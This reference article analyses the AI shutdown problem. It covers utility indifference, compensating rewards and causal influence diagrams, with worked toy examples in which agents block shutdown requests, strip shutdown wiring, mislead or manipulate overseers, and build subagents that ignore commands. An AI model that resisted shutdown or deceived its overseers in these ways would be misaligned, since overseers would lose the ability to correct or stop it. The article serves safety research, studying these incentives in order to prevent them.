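# Causal influence diagrams and the shutdown incentives of utility-indifferent agents

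## The shutdown problem and how causal influence diagrams represent it

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that switches off when a human asks it to and gains nothing by interfering with the request. An agent here is any system that chooses its actions to maximize a numerical score, called its utility or reward. Utility indifference is one of the oldest proposed solutions. The designers give the agent a compensating reward when the request arrives, set so that the agent is no better or worse off for having received it. Researchers soon found cases in which humans still lose control of such an agent. Causal influence diagrams are a graphical notation for decision problems. They show which variables an agent can affect, which it can observe and which determine its utility, making it possible to identify more exactly where utility indifference works and where it fails.

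### Why an agent might resist shutdown

Suppose an agent maximises the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. In most situations that value is higher if the agent keeps working than if somebody switches it off or replaces its goal, so the agent has a reason to prevent both. This holds for almost any goal and requires no survival instinct or ill will. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) took this argument from Stephen Omohundro, who had described protecting one's current goals as an intermediate aim that nearly all intelligent agents would share. They added that a better-informed agent is no safer. An agent that maximises U may learn that its programmers meant it to maximise a different function, U*, but it still uses U to evaluate the change. By that standard the change is usually a loss, so the agent has a reason to hide the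 mismatch from the people who could correct it.

The argument matters because designers rarely specify exactly what they want. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, describes an agent that played the racing game Coast Runners for points and learned to collect power-ups repeatedly without completing the track. Its designers could stop it and fix the scoring. A more capable agent with an equally wrong goal might have both the motive and the ability to interfere.

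The shutdown problem concerns idealised maximisers whose goals extend into the future. Ordinary software stops when someone presses a button. According to Soares and colleagues, the problem starts when an agent has enough autonomy to consider disabling the shutdown code, physically keeping people from the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building new agents that have no button.

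They call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and they list four things that this involves at the least:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least to notify the programmers.
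4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. Any agent that it builds must be corrigible too.

Soares and colleagues reject one obvious way to get this conduct, which is to subtract from the agent's utility for each lie, each blocked button and each successor without a button. The penalty leaves the gain from deception in place, so the agent has a reason to look for ways of misleading its programmers that its built-in definition of "deception" doesn't cover. They think making the agent uncertain about its own goal works no better. An agent that has to maximise people's internal satisfaction, but is unsure what produces it, would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work best, and would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off for drugging people. They want an agent that has nothing to gain from resistance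 to begin with. Checking whether a design meets this condition requires a way to work out what incentives the design creates.

The simplified, formal version of the problem has three steps: the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. A utility function that solves this problem must give the agent an incentive to shut down after a press, and no incentive to prevent or cause one. It must favour building other agents only to the extent that they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal. The third informal criterion, repairing broken safety measures, has no separate item in the formal list.

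### Nodes, arrows and policies

Decision analysts have long used influence diagrams to help people choose well. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict the behaviour of a system trained to maximise an objective. Its causal influence diagrams are graphs with three types of node. Decision nodes represent what the agent chooses, utility nodes represent what it tries to maximise, and structure nodes represent everything else in the situation, such as a user's opinions or the state of a wire. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop, and no arrow leaves a utility node.

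An arrow from a variable to a decision marks an observation: the agent knows the variable's value when it makes the decision, though it may ignore this information. If there is no such arrow, the agent cannot observe the variable directly. If no chain of arrows leads from a decision to a variable, the agent cannot affect that variable by that decision.

In one example from Everitt and colleagues, a system picks posts for a user and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the posts and opinions together affect the clicks. The graph shows a direct path from the decision to the utility and another through the user's opinions, but not how much each path contributes to the utility.

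For that one needs a structural causal influence model, which consists of the diagram plus a function for every node except the decisions. The function fixes the value of a node V as

$$V = f^V(\mathrm{Pa}^V, \mathcal{E}^V)$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}^V$ are the parents of V, the nodes with an arrow into it, and $\mathcal{E}^V$ is a random input that stands for whatever the model leaves out. The random inputs are independent of one another. All chance in the environment comes from them, so their values and the agent's decisions together determine everything else.

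Decision nodes have no function until the agent adopts a policy, π, which contains a rule for each decision that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Every node then has a function, so the model gives a probability for every outcome and an expected utility, $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. Several policies can tie for optimal, and Everitt and colleagues say there is an incentive for a behaviour only if every optimal policy includes it.

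### Interventions and nested counterfactuals

Carey uses a garden sprinkler to explain what makes the diagrams causal. The sprinkler is on half the time. The grass is healthy with probability 0.9 when the sprinkler is on and 0.1 when it is off. Someone who sees healthy grass should raise their estimate of the chance that the sprinkler is on from 0.5 to 0.9, but someone who transplants healthy grass into the garden should keep it at 0.5, because they have learned nothing about the sprinkler.

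Transplanting the grass is an intervention. The notation do(X=x) means that something outside the model sets the variable X to the value x. Formally, the intervention replaces the function that determines X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. X then no longer depends on its usual causes, but the variables downstream of X still depend on it in the same way.

Counterfactual questions need more than this, because they concern what would have happened in a particular case that has already occurred. In a variation on the sprinkler example, suppose that 90% of lawns need water and the other 10% thrive only when dry. Alternatively, suppose that 80% need water, 10% always thrive, and 10% never do. Under both suppositions, the grass is healthy with probability 0.9 if one turns the sprinkler on and 0.1 if one turns it off, so no experiment with the sprinkler would distinguish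 them. Now suppose a lawn is healthy today, but we don't know whether the sprinkler was on. The probability that it would be healthy with the sprinkler on is 0.9 under the first supposition and 1 under the second. A structural model can answer such questions because it has explicit functions and random inputs. One updates the distribution of the random inputs using what one knows about the case, holds that distribution fixed, and recalculates the outcome with the change in place.

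The incentive definitions rely on a further step, the *nested* counterfactual. Let W be a variable that lies between a decision and the utility, and write $W_d$ for the value that W would take if the decision were d. Then $U_{W_d}$ is the utility that results when W takes that value while the decision itself stays as the policy made it. For any setting ε of the random inputs,

$$U_{W_d}(\varepsilon) = U_w(\varepsilon), \quad \text{where } w = W_d(\varepsilon).$$

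In the example with the posts, let W be the user's opinion and d the choice of apolitical posts. The nested counterfactual is then the number of clicks from a user who sees the posts the system actually chose but holds the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced. The hypothetical decision d affects the utility only through W, so the agent's gains through W can be separated from its other gains.

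No experimenter can produce such a user, since the same person would have to see both sets of posts and be affected by only one. Carey acknowledges that critics have objected to quantities of this sort because estimating them from data requires assumptions that no experiment could test. The objection applies to measuring the incentives of a real system, but not to a model that specifies every function, since the nested counterfactual can then be calculated from those functions.

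### The shutdown problem as a diagram

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a shutdown problem as a structural causal influence model in which one agent makes two decisions and which contains the path

D1 → H → D2 → S → U.

D1 is what the agent does before the human gives an instruction. H, the shutdown signal, is that instruction, with H=0 if the human asks for shutdown and H=1 if the human lets the agent carry on. D2 is what the agent does afterwards. S is the shutdown event, with S=0 if the agent and any subagents (other systems it has set to work) have actually shut down. U is the human's utility. Each arrow in the path may stand for a longer chain of causes, and a particular problem can have more variables and arrows, such as an arrow from D1 to S that bypasses H.

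U is the human's utility, and the agent may be maximising something else. When Carey and Everitt analyse methods of training or design, they give the agent its own reward, R. Designers want a shutdown signal mainly because R differs from U. As Carey and Everitt point out, designers who could write down U accurately could build an agent that maximises it, and would have much less need for instructions.

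Carey and Everitt use separate nodes for the agent's response D2 and the shutdown event S because the agent's choice does not always determine whether shutdown happens. At D1 the agent may have created subagents that ignore commands. It can then sincerely choose to stop at D2 while the subagents keep running, so that S is not 0. A human can also bring about S=0 by pulling the plug on a robot, whatever the robot chooses at D2. A *shutdown channel* thus links the signal to the shutdown event. It may consist of wiring, software or the obedience of subagents, and it can fail even if the agent is willing to stop, which a model with a single node for "the agent obeys" could not represent.

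Carey and Everitt's definition departs from earlier models in two other ways. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, the human chooses rationally or close to it. Carey and Everitt treat H as an ordinary structure node, so the human can follow any rule, including an irrational one. They also include the human's utility explicitly in the model, which Soares and colleagues had not done. The definition leaves out repeated oversight, since it has only one yes-or-no instruction. Carey and Everitt answer that one can treat each moment of a longer interaction as a separate shutdown problem, with D1 standing for all the decisions up to then.

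The second decision creates a small technical complication, because Everitt and colleagues developed their incentive concepts for diagrams with one decision. They mention a standard workaround, which is to fix the rule for the later decision in advance and study the earlier one alone.

Carey and Everitt illustrate the definition with a chatbot rewarded in training for keeping people in conversation. The user either values the conversation (L=1) or does not (L=0), with equal probability. At D1, the chatbot chooses whether to manipulate the user. The user asks for shutdown exactly when L=0 if not manipulated, and exactly when L=1 if manipulated. At D2, the chatbot chooses whether to stop, and in this simple case its choice determines whether shutdown occurs. The user's utility is 1 if the chatbot continues a conversation the user values, -1 if it continues one the user does not value, and 0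 if it stops.

If the bot doesn't manipulate the user and does as the user asks, the user's expected utility is 1/2. If it manipulates the user first and then does as the user asks, expected utility is -1/2, because the bot ends the conversation with users who want to talk and continues it with users who don't. So an agent can follow every instruction and still do harm if it has manipulated the user into changing those instructions.

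The chatbot example also illustrates the causal notation. When the bot refrains from manipulation, *observing* H=1 shows that the user values the conversation. The intervention do(H=1) gives no information about this, so L's two values remain equally likely. A nested counterfactual can give H the value it would have had under manipulation, while the bot still refrains from manipulating and does as asked. The user's expected utility then drops from 1/2 to -1/2, the same as if the bot had manipulated the user. In this model, manipulation therefore harms the user only through its effect on the request.

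### An example with four options

The chatbot can interfere in only one way, and it would be useful to compare several. The following example was constructed for this reference.

An agent is at work on a task. Running on is harmful in half of cases, and by default the human asks for shutdown in exactly those cases. The agent does not know at D1 which kind of case it is in. As long as the shutdown wiring is intact, H=0 stops the agent whatever it does at D2. The task reward is 10 if the agent runs on and 0 if it stops. At D1 the agent has four options:

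- It can LEAVE things alone.
- It can BLOCK the request at a cost of 1, so that the human never manages to issue it and H is always 1.
- It can STRIP parts from the shutdown wiring and use them for the task, which adds 2. The human still asks for shutdown in the harmful cases, but the signal no longer works and the agent runs on.
- It can CHARM the human with misleading reports, which adds 1 and makes the human miss half of the harmful cases. The request then comes in a quarter of all cases.

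The additions and the cost change only the reward for continuing to run; an agent that stops always gets 0. The human's utility is 4 if the agent continues a harmless run, -10 if it continues a harmful one, and 0 if it shuts down.

A plain maximiser is an agent that maximises the expected task reward and gets no compensation for shutting down. Since the reward for shutting down is 0, the value of each option is the probability that the agent keeps running times the reward it gets if it does.

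| Option at D1 | Probability of running on | Reward for running on | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAVE | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| BLOCK | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| STRIP | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| CHARM | 0.75 | 11 | 8.25 |

The plain maximiser chooses STRIP, and every other form of interference also scores higher than LEAVE. The human's utility does not affect this ranking because the agent's objective does not include it.

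These figures depend on the intact wiring. If the wiring only delivered a message and left the shutdown decision to D2, a plain maximiser would ignore the message and always keep running. LEAVE would then be worth 10, and BLOCK, still worth 9, would be wasted effort. STRIP and CHARM would still be worth more than LEAVE, at 12 and 11, but only because each brings extra reward.

With the wiring as described, all three options gain over LEAVE by running on when the human wanted a stop, and STRIP and CHARM also gain in a second way. STRIP leads LEAVE by 7 points, with 5 from the extra running and 2 from the salvaged parts. CHARM leads by 3.25, with 2.5 from the extra running and 0.75 from the reports. BLOCK gains the same 5 points from running on as STRIP but loses 1 point and has no other benefit, so it leads by 4.

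## How utility indifference works and the counterexamples found without diagrams

### Armstrong's detonator

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy it at the first hint of defection. This gives little protection, because a capable AI that means to defect will first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong then supposed that the AI valued an explosion exactly as much as no explosion. It might still defect, but it would probably leave the explosives alone, because dealing with them would add a step to its plan that could fail.

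Armstrong's method for producing this indifference is meant for a utility function too complicated for the designers to read. Designers who knew what utility the AI assigned to successful defection could give destruction the same utility, but they would simply lower the utility of defection instead. The method uses a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement, that comes out as 0 or 1. The designers arrange for X=1 to set off the explosives, and they correct the AI's utility function u so that it values X=0 and X=1 equally.

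The correction compares possible worlds that share the same history up to X. For a given history, let $E_0$ be the worlds in which X=0 and $E_1$ the worlds in which X=1, and let $\bar{u}$ stand for the expected utility of a set of worlds. The corrected function v equals u wherever X=0. Wherever X=1, it is

$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - \bar{u}(E_1) + \bar{u}(E_0).$$

If the AI expects a utility of 100 when X=0 and 5 when X=1, the correction adds 95 to the utility of every world in which X=1. Armstrong proved that an AI that maximises the corrected utility, v, makes the same decisions before X whatever the probability of X=1.

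He preferred a quantum measurement to other chance events because its probability stays constant. If the AI became certain that X could not be 0, the correction would require dividing zero by zero. He was less confident about an AI that rewrites itself. He thought it would normally keep the correction but might undermine it, for instance by raising the utility of defection in worlds where X never happens.

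A shutdown request differs from a quantum measurement because a person decides whether to make it. That decision depends on what the agent has done and on what the person knows, and the agent can influence both.

### From a fixed payment to a compensating reward

*Corrigibility* applied the idea to shutdown requests. Three of its authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the fourth was Armstrong. MIRI announced the paper on its website in October 2014 (*New paper*, 2014), three months before the workshop that published it.

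Soares and colleagues gave the agent two utility functions. The normal one, $R^N$, describes its task, and the shutdown one, $R^S$, rewards it for shutting down properly. The simplest way to combine them is to use $R^N$ if no shutdown request comes and $R^S$ if one does, with a fixed reward for shutting down. They proved that the agent will give up utility to prevent requests if this reward is too low, and to cause them if it is too high. In the four-option example, if the reward for stopping is c, LEAVE is worth 5 + c/2 and BLOCK is worth 9, so the agent prefers BLOCK to LEAVE whenever c is below 8. A reward that is too high may be more dangerous, because an agent that cannot press its own button might deliberately do harm so that its programmers press it.

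Designers also can't work out the right amount of compensation once and keep using it. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. It can now achieve much more by continuing to run, so the original compensation is less than what it would lose by shutting down.

Their solution is a payment that adjusts to the agent's situation. Let $d_1$ be the agent's decision at D1. The agent maximises

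$$R = \begin{cases} R^N & \text{if } H=1 \\ R^S + f(d_1) & \text{if } H=0 \end{cases}$$

with the compensation

$$f(d_1) = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1; d_1] - \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H=0; d_1].$$

Each expectation is conditional on $d_1$. The first term of f is a bonus equal to what the agent would have expected to collect if no request had come, which removes its reason to prevent a request. The subtracted term cancels what the agent expects to collect from $R^S$, which removes its reason to provoke a request.

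The term f has a definite value even though it depends on what the agent will do at D2, where the agent maximises a reward that contains f. By D2 the agent has already made its first decision, so $f(d_1)$ is a fixed number, and adding a fixed number to every option does not change which option is best. After H=0 the agent therefore maximises $R^S$, which means shutting down if it still can, and after H=1 it maximises $R^N$. Its behaviour at D2 does not depend on the value of f, so the definition is not circular.

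What is a first decision worth to such an agent? If the request comes, the two $R^S$ terms cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid H=0; d_1] = \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H=0; d_1] + f(d_1) = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1; d_1].$$

If no request comes, the agent expects $\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1; d_1]$ by definition. Writing p for the probability of a request after $d_1$, the overall expectation is

$$\mathbb{E}[R; d_1] = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1; d_1] + p\,\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1; d_1] = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1; d_1].$$

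The probability p has dropped out, so the agent will not give up any normal reward merely to change it. $R^S$ has dropped out too, so at D1 the agent behaves exactly like a maximiser of $R^N$ that believes no request will come.

Accounts of the method differ in some details. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on an online reference site, attributes a version with two utility functions to the 2010 report, but Armstrong corrected a single function and had no separate shutdown goal. Carey and Everitt restate the method as an algorithm, and in their preprint its last line adds f to $R^N$ where the derivation needs $R^S$. This looks like a slip, since an earlier line of the same algorithm has $R^S in that place$. As written, the last line would make the agent keep maximising $R^N$ after a request, with no reason to shut down.

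In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) extended the compensating reward to any planned change of goal. In their example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands to people who are old enough to drink and later works at the bar. A human checks 1% of the people whose age the robot has not checked, and the robot loses 1 for each mistake the human finds. At the bar, it gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. If it maximises the sum of these rewards, it gives everyone a wristband, which earns an expected 0.99 per person, compared with about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to people who look old enough.

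The remedy is a correction to the robot's reward when it moves to the bar. The correction adds what the robot could still have earned under the wristband reward and subtracts what it now expects to earn from drinks. The robot then gains nothing from extra wristbands, so it gives them only to people who look old enough, and it still serves drinks properly afterwards. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the correction is not stable, because the robot would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected bar earnings, which would give the robot a small incentive to keep the correction.

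### The four options with compensation

To apply the formula to the four-option example, let $R^S$ be 0 if the agent stops after a request and -20 if it is still running. The wiring is the only way to stop the agent, so after STRIP the agent keeps running even if it would choose to stop.

| Option at D1 | $R^N$ if no request comes | $R^S$ if a request comes | Compensation f | Total if a request comes | Agent's score |
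|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAVE | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| BLOCK | 9 | – | – | – | 9 |
| STRIP | 12 | -20 | 32 | 12 | 12 |
| CHARM | 11 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

BLOCK has gaps because no request can get through, so f is undefined. This doesn't matter here, since the agent would never receive f, but a general proof has to exclude such cases. Carey and Everitt's proof about utility indifference does this by assuming that both instructions have some chance of occurring whatever the agent does.

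The agent no longer blocks the request. BLOCK led LEAVE by 4 points for the plain maximiser and now trails by 1, because blocking itself takes away 1 point. STRIP's lead has fallen from 7 points to 2 and CHARM's from 3.25 to 1. The compensation has removed everything the agent gained by continuing to run when the human wanted it to stop, but the salvaged parts are still worth 2 points and the misleading reports are still worth 1. So the agent strips the wiring, and if it could not do that, it would mislead the human.

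A fixed compensation would have prevented the stripping. If the designers had added 10 to $R^S$, STRIP would give 12 in half of cases and -10 in the other half, an average of 1, against 10 for LEAVE. When the compensation is adjustable, stripping the wiring lowers $R^S$ by 20 and raises the compensation by 20, so the agent's total is unchanged. The adjustment that keeps the agent indifferent after a lottery win also compensates it for disabling its own shutdown.

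### Shutdown equipment and subagents

Soares and colleagues proved this result in general. When one first action has a higher expected $R^N$ if no request comes and another has a higher expected $R^S$ if one does, a utility-indifferent agent chooses the action with the higher expected $R^N$, however small that advantage is and however large the loss in $R^S$. The theorem follows from the derivation because $R^S$ does not appear in the value of a first decision. In the example of STRIP and LEAVE, the advantage is 2 and the loss is 20.

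Their own illustration concerns subagents. An agent is about to start a construction project and will write the software that controls the heavy machinery. It could write software that safely stops the machines when someone presses the shutdown button. If that takes any extra time or computing power, the agent won't do it, even if $R^S$ severely penalizes machines that keep moving after a press. The same reasoning applies when the agent acquires hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its own code.

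Carey and Everitt separately describe the case of a shutdown apparatus that is useful only during shutdown. They credit this observation to Soares and colleagues, who stated the theorem for actions in general without singling out equipment. The restriction to equipment with no other use matters because, if the task also depends on the wiring, stripping it lowers $R^N$ and the agent has an ordinary reason to leave it alone. If keeping the equipment does not lower $R^N$ at all, the agent has no preference either way.

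Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, made a related argument, which Arbital reports. They were suspicious of the compensation because it subtracts the shutdown utility. An agent that makes a series of decisions has to recalculate the compensation as it goes. If it ignores these future recalculations, it will disapprove of the figures its later selves use. If it takes them into account, any policy that ruins its performance after a shutdown request also increases its compensation. An agent able to modify itself would then drop its shutdown function.

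Soares and colleagues doubted that a small repair would fix this. A true maximiser of $R^N$ sacrifices the ability to shut down for any gain in $R^N$, so an agent cannot both behave exactly like one before the request and protect that ability. Designers have to decide how much the agent should give up to protect it. Requiring the agent to put this protection above everything else would be a bad choice, because it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down if asked. According to Soares and colleagues, another version of indifference by Armstrong, then forthcoming, avoids this particular failure but still makes the agent act on incorrect beliefs and take bad gambles.

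### Routing around the button

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, reached a similar conclusion using a series of small decision trees. The paper is mainly about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an AI system does not know what the human values and learns it from the human's behaviour. Carey assumed that programmers might make a mistake in such a system, so in his trees its reward function has a sign error with probability 0.1.

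The system chooses between a safe path, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, worth 2 or -50 with equal probability. With the sign error, the system believes the bad result is worth 54, so it takes the risky path whatever the human recommends. The human then loses 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers their expected reward by 2.5. Since the human never gains more than 2, the expected total is negative.

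Carey then placed a shutdown button on the risky path and hard-coded the system to obey it. The human can now recommend the safe path and press the button if the system takes the risky one, for an expected reward of 0.9. But this fails if the system can reach the risky outcome by a detour that avoids the button. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help either, because even a correctly programmed system shuts down and the human gains nothing.

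A compensating reward works better, but only in some cases. What Carey calls a very naive version of utility indifference gives a system that reaches the button as much reward for shutting down as it would expect from carrying on. If the detour slightly reduces the system's reward, it goes past the button and the human can stop it. If the detour slightly increases its reward, it takes the detour, and no strategy gives the human a positive expected reward. Carey thought a small gain as realistic as a small loss, since the system might find another use for the button's materials or computing resources. He added that the detour could equally represent a system removing the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown, so the example also covers subagents.

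The compensation in *Corrigibility* has the same gap. It makes a request and no request equally good after any given first action, but doesn't make the first actions themselves equally good. The agent in the four-option example rejects BLOCK only because blocking subtracts 1 from the score. If blocking added 1 instead, BLOCK would score 11 and beat LEAVE.

Carey considered a different compensation, equal to the utility the system would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether, detour included. The system would then gain nothing from the detour. But it would also be indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative, so the theory would often not determine what it does. The designers could have it follow the human's instruction to break ties. However, ties would arise wherever its actions could change the probability of shutdown, and deferring in all those situations would take away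 much of the autonomy that made the system worth building, a problem Carey left unsolved.

### Gambling on the absence of a request

Before a shutdown request, a utility-indifferent agent plans as if no request will come. Armstrong and O'Rourke proved that designers can safely produce this behavior for an event whose probability the agent cannot affect. If the agent gets a constant reward whenever the event happens, it behaves as if the event were impossible. But an agent can affect the probability of a shutdown request, and Soares and colleagues used a toy model to show what goes wrong in that case.

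The agent in the model gets a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can watch the toss, or it can build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. If it watches, the absence of a press is not evidence of how the coin landed, and its expected reward is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Its expected reward given no press is then 10, and the compensation gives it the same 10 after a press. So it builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

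With higher stakes, the same reasoning would lead an agent to take wild gambles and arrange for its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes. An agent without access to its button might commit itself to destructive acts whenever things go badly, so that the humans press the button. The figures for the four options don't show this behavior because the task there gives the same reward in harmful and harmless cases, so learning that no shutdown request has come doesn't raise the expected reward.

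Arbital describes the same behaviour in a simpler scheme, in which the agent always weights the normal utility at 0.75 and the shutdown utility at 0.25. Such an agent could buy a lottery ticket and commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses. It would then act as if the ticket had a 75% chance of winning.

Soares and colleagues thought this problem might be easier to solve than the loss of shutdown behaviour. The agent treats its own commitment as evidence about how the coin lands, although only the commitment's causal effect on the coin matters. They suggested replacing the conditional expectation with some form of counterfactual reasoning. Causal indifference, proposed later, does this by setting the signal instead of conditioning on it.

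### The misinformed overseer

Carey and Everitt also list as a weakness that the agent has no reason to ensure that it receives the correct instruction. They credit this point to Soares and colleagues too, but in their own words. *Corrigibility* comes closest to it when it informally extends the coin example. Suppose that the humans tend to press the button just when the agent gets what its flawed utility function counts as very good news. The agent then gains by modifying the humans so that they stop doing this. Soares and colleagues did not model this case or prove a theorem about it.

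Carey and Everitt gave a toy model in which the human is equally likely to want shutdown or not, and asks for it exactly when they want it, unless the agent manipulates them first. A manipulated human may fail to ask. Manipulation also raises the agent's normal reward when no request comes, so the agent manipulates. The agent in the four-option example is in the same position once STRIP is unavailable, and it chooses CHARM for a gain of 1.

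The agent in this model is obedient and shuts down whenever the human asks. The harm comes from cases where the human wanted a shutdown but did not ask for one, each of which has a utility of -4. The human's expected utility is -1/4, whereas it would be 0 if the agent always shut down.

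## The incentive to control the shutdown signal

If the utility-indifferent agent in the four-option example can't strip the wiring, it chooses CHARM, and the human requests shutdown in a quarter of all cases instead of half. CHARM's misleading reports also add a point to the agent's reward. The agent may have misled the human to reduce shutdown requests, or it may have done so for the point and reduced the requests as a side effect. The scores don't show which, because each score combines all of an option's effects. Distinguishing the two requires a definition of an incentive that concerns a single variable, in this case the signal H.

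### Value of control

Decision analysts define the *value of control* of a variable as the amount by which an agent's maximum expected utility would rise if the agent could set that variable. Carey gives the example of a player who earns 1 for correctly guessing how an unseen fair coin has landed and 0 for a wrong guess. The player's maximum expected payoff is 0.5. A player who could place the coin heads up would always guess correctly and earn 1, so the coin's value of control is 0.5.

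To set a variable X, in this sense, is to replace its function with a new one, $g^X$, that uses the same inputs. Everitt and colleagues define X as having positive value of control if

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{g^X}].$$

When STRIP is unavailable, the plain maximiser's best option is BLOCK, which gives a reward of 9. If it could set H to 1 directly, it could choose CHARM, keep running in every case and get a reward of 11. The value of control of H is therefore 2.

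In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) said that an agent has an *intervention incentive* on every variable with positive value of control. They showed that once the arrows into the decision from observations that cannot improve it are deleted, a diagram allows an intervention incentive on X exactly when some directed path still leads from X to a utility node.

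One example is a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. It receives the step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance calculated from that count. The system would gain if the user exercised more, since exercise improves fitness. It would also gain from better tracker firmware, because a more accurate step count allows a better recommendation. It would gain nothing from changing the distance estimate, since the estimate contains no information beyond the step count.

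The measure's weakness is that it ignores what the agent can affect. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it has no way to bring that about. The same is true of shutdown. Suppose the agent works in a sealed room and nothing it does reaches the human. It still loses 10 points to a request in half of cases, so H has a value of control of 5, even though the agent cannot affect H.

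The 2019 paper acknowledges that an agent can value control over something it cannot influence. Everitt and colleagues write that we may wish gravity were weaker without being able to do much about it. They defend including such variables because a diagram only approximates reality and may be missing an arrow. For instance, someone had shown that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game makes the game run arbitrary code, which in principle would let a player rewrite the score. Value of control is therefore useful for deciding what to protect when the diagram may be incomplete, but it picks out too many variables when the aim is to predict what an agent will try to do.

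### The instrumental control incentive

An agent uses a variable as a tool only if its decision affects the variable and the variable affects its utility. The nested counterfactual $U_{X_d}$ captures both effects, because the alternative decision d changes this utility only through X.

Carey and colleagues illustrate this with a lecturer who wants good test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results. Suppose the lecturer keeps the lecture offline. The nested counterfactual is the test results students would get if they had no online lecture but attended as if they had one. If these differ from the actual results, the decision affects the results through attendance. Student illness also affects attendance, and the lecturer would eliminate illness if that were possible. But putting a lecture online doesn't change who is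 ill, so substituting the illness that would have occurred under the other decision doesn't change the results.

The 2021 definition turns this comparison into an incentive. Let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy and $\mathrm{pa}^D$ what the agent observes when it decides. An *instrumental control incentive* on X is present if, for every optimal policy,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D].$$

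The 2021 paper does not specify how to choose d. In the 2020 version, Carey and colleagues require only that the two sides differ for at least one alternative decision, given at least one observation that can occur. Statisticians who study causation call this difference a natural indirect effect.

The plain maximiser that cannot strip the wiring blocks the request and earns 9 in every case. If d is LEAVE, $H_d$ is the signal that would have come if the agent had left things alone. An agent that blocks the request but receives $H_d$ keeps running in only half of cases, so it expects 4.5 after the deduction for blocking. Because 4.5 differs from 9, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on H.

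Reducing the reward for interference does not remove the incentive to control the signal. Suppose that blocking reduced the agent's reward by 8 points instead of 1 and that CHARM were unavailable. The agent would then choose LEAVE, which is worth 5, over BLOCK, which is worth 2. But if the agent chose LEAVE and H took the value it would have had under BLOCK, the agent would always keep running and would expect the full reward of 10. The agent therefore still has an incentive to control H, even though blocking would leave it worse off than LEAVE. If it later had a way to block the request that reduced its reward by less than 5 points, it would use it.

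An agent can also lack the incentive for a bad reason: it has already made the shutdown request ineffective. With STRIP available again, the plain maximiser strips the wiring and earns 12 whatever the human asks for. No substitution for H changes that figure, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the signal.

### What a diagram can rule out

Someone who knows the causal structure of a situation but not the numbers can still say something about this incentive. According to Everitt and colleagues, a diagram with one decision D admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from D through X to a utility node:

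$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U.$$

To *admit* an incentive means that at least one choice of functions for the diagram produces it.

One half of the proof shows that there is no incentive to control X unless a directed path runs from D to U through X. Without such a path, either no directed path leads from D to X, or none leads from X to U. In the first case, the decision has no effect on X, so $X_d(\varepsilon) = X(\varepsilon)$ for every setting ε of the random inputs, and the substitution replaces X with the value it already had. In the second case, X has no effect on utility, so $U_x(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$ for any value x. Either way, U and $U_{X_d}$ are equal for every ε, so their expectations are equal too.

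The other half of the proof shows that if a diagram does contain the path, the incentive exists in at least one model of that diagram. In this model, every variable takes the value 0 or 1. Each variable on the path after D copies the one before it, and all variables off the path are 0. Utility then equals D, so the only optimal policy is to choose D=1, which yields a utility of 1. If X is then given the value it would have had under D=0, the variables after X copy that 0 along to the utility node, and utility falls to 0.

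A missing path rules out the incentive whatever the functions are, but a path shows only that some functions would produce the incentive, and the functions in the proof are artificially simple. In the content-recommendation example, the criterion can rule out an incentive to control the user's *original* opinions, which the posts cannot affect, but not the opinions the user has after seeing them. Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the diagram allows it, and that the diagram does not show how strong the incentive is.

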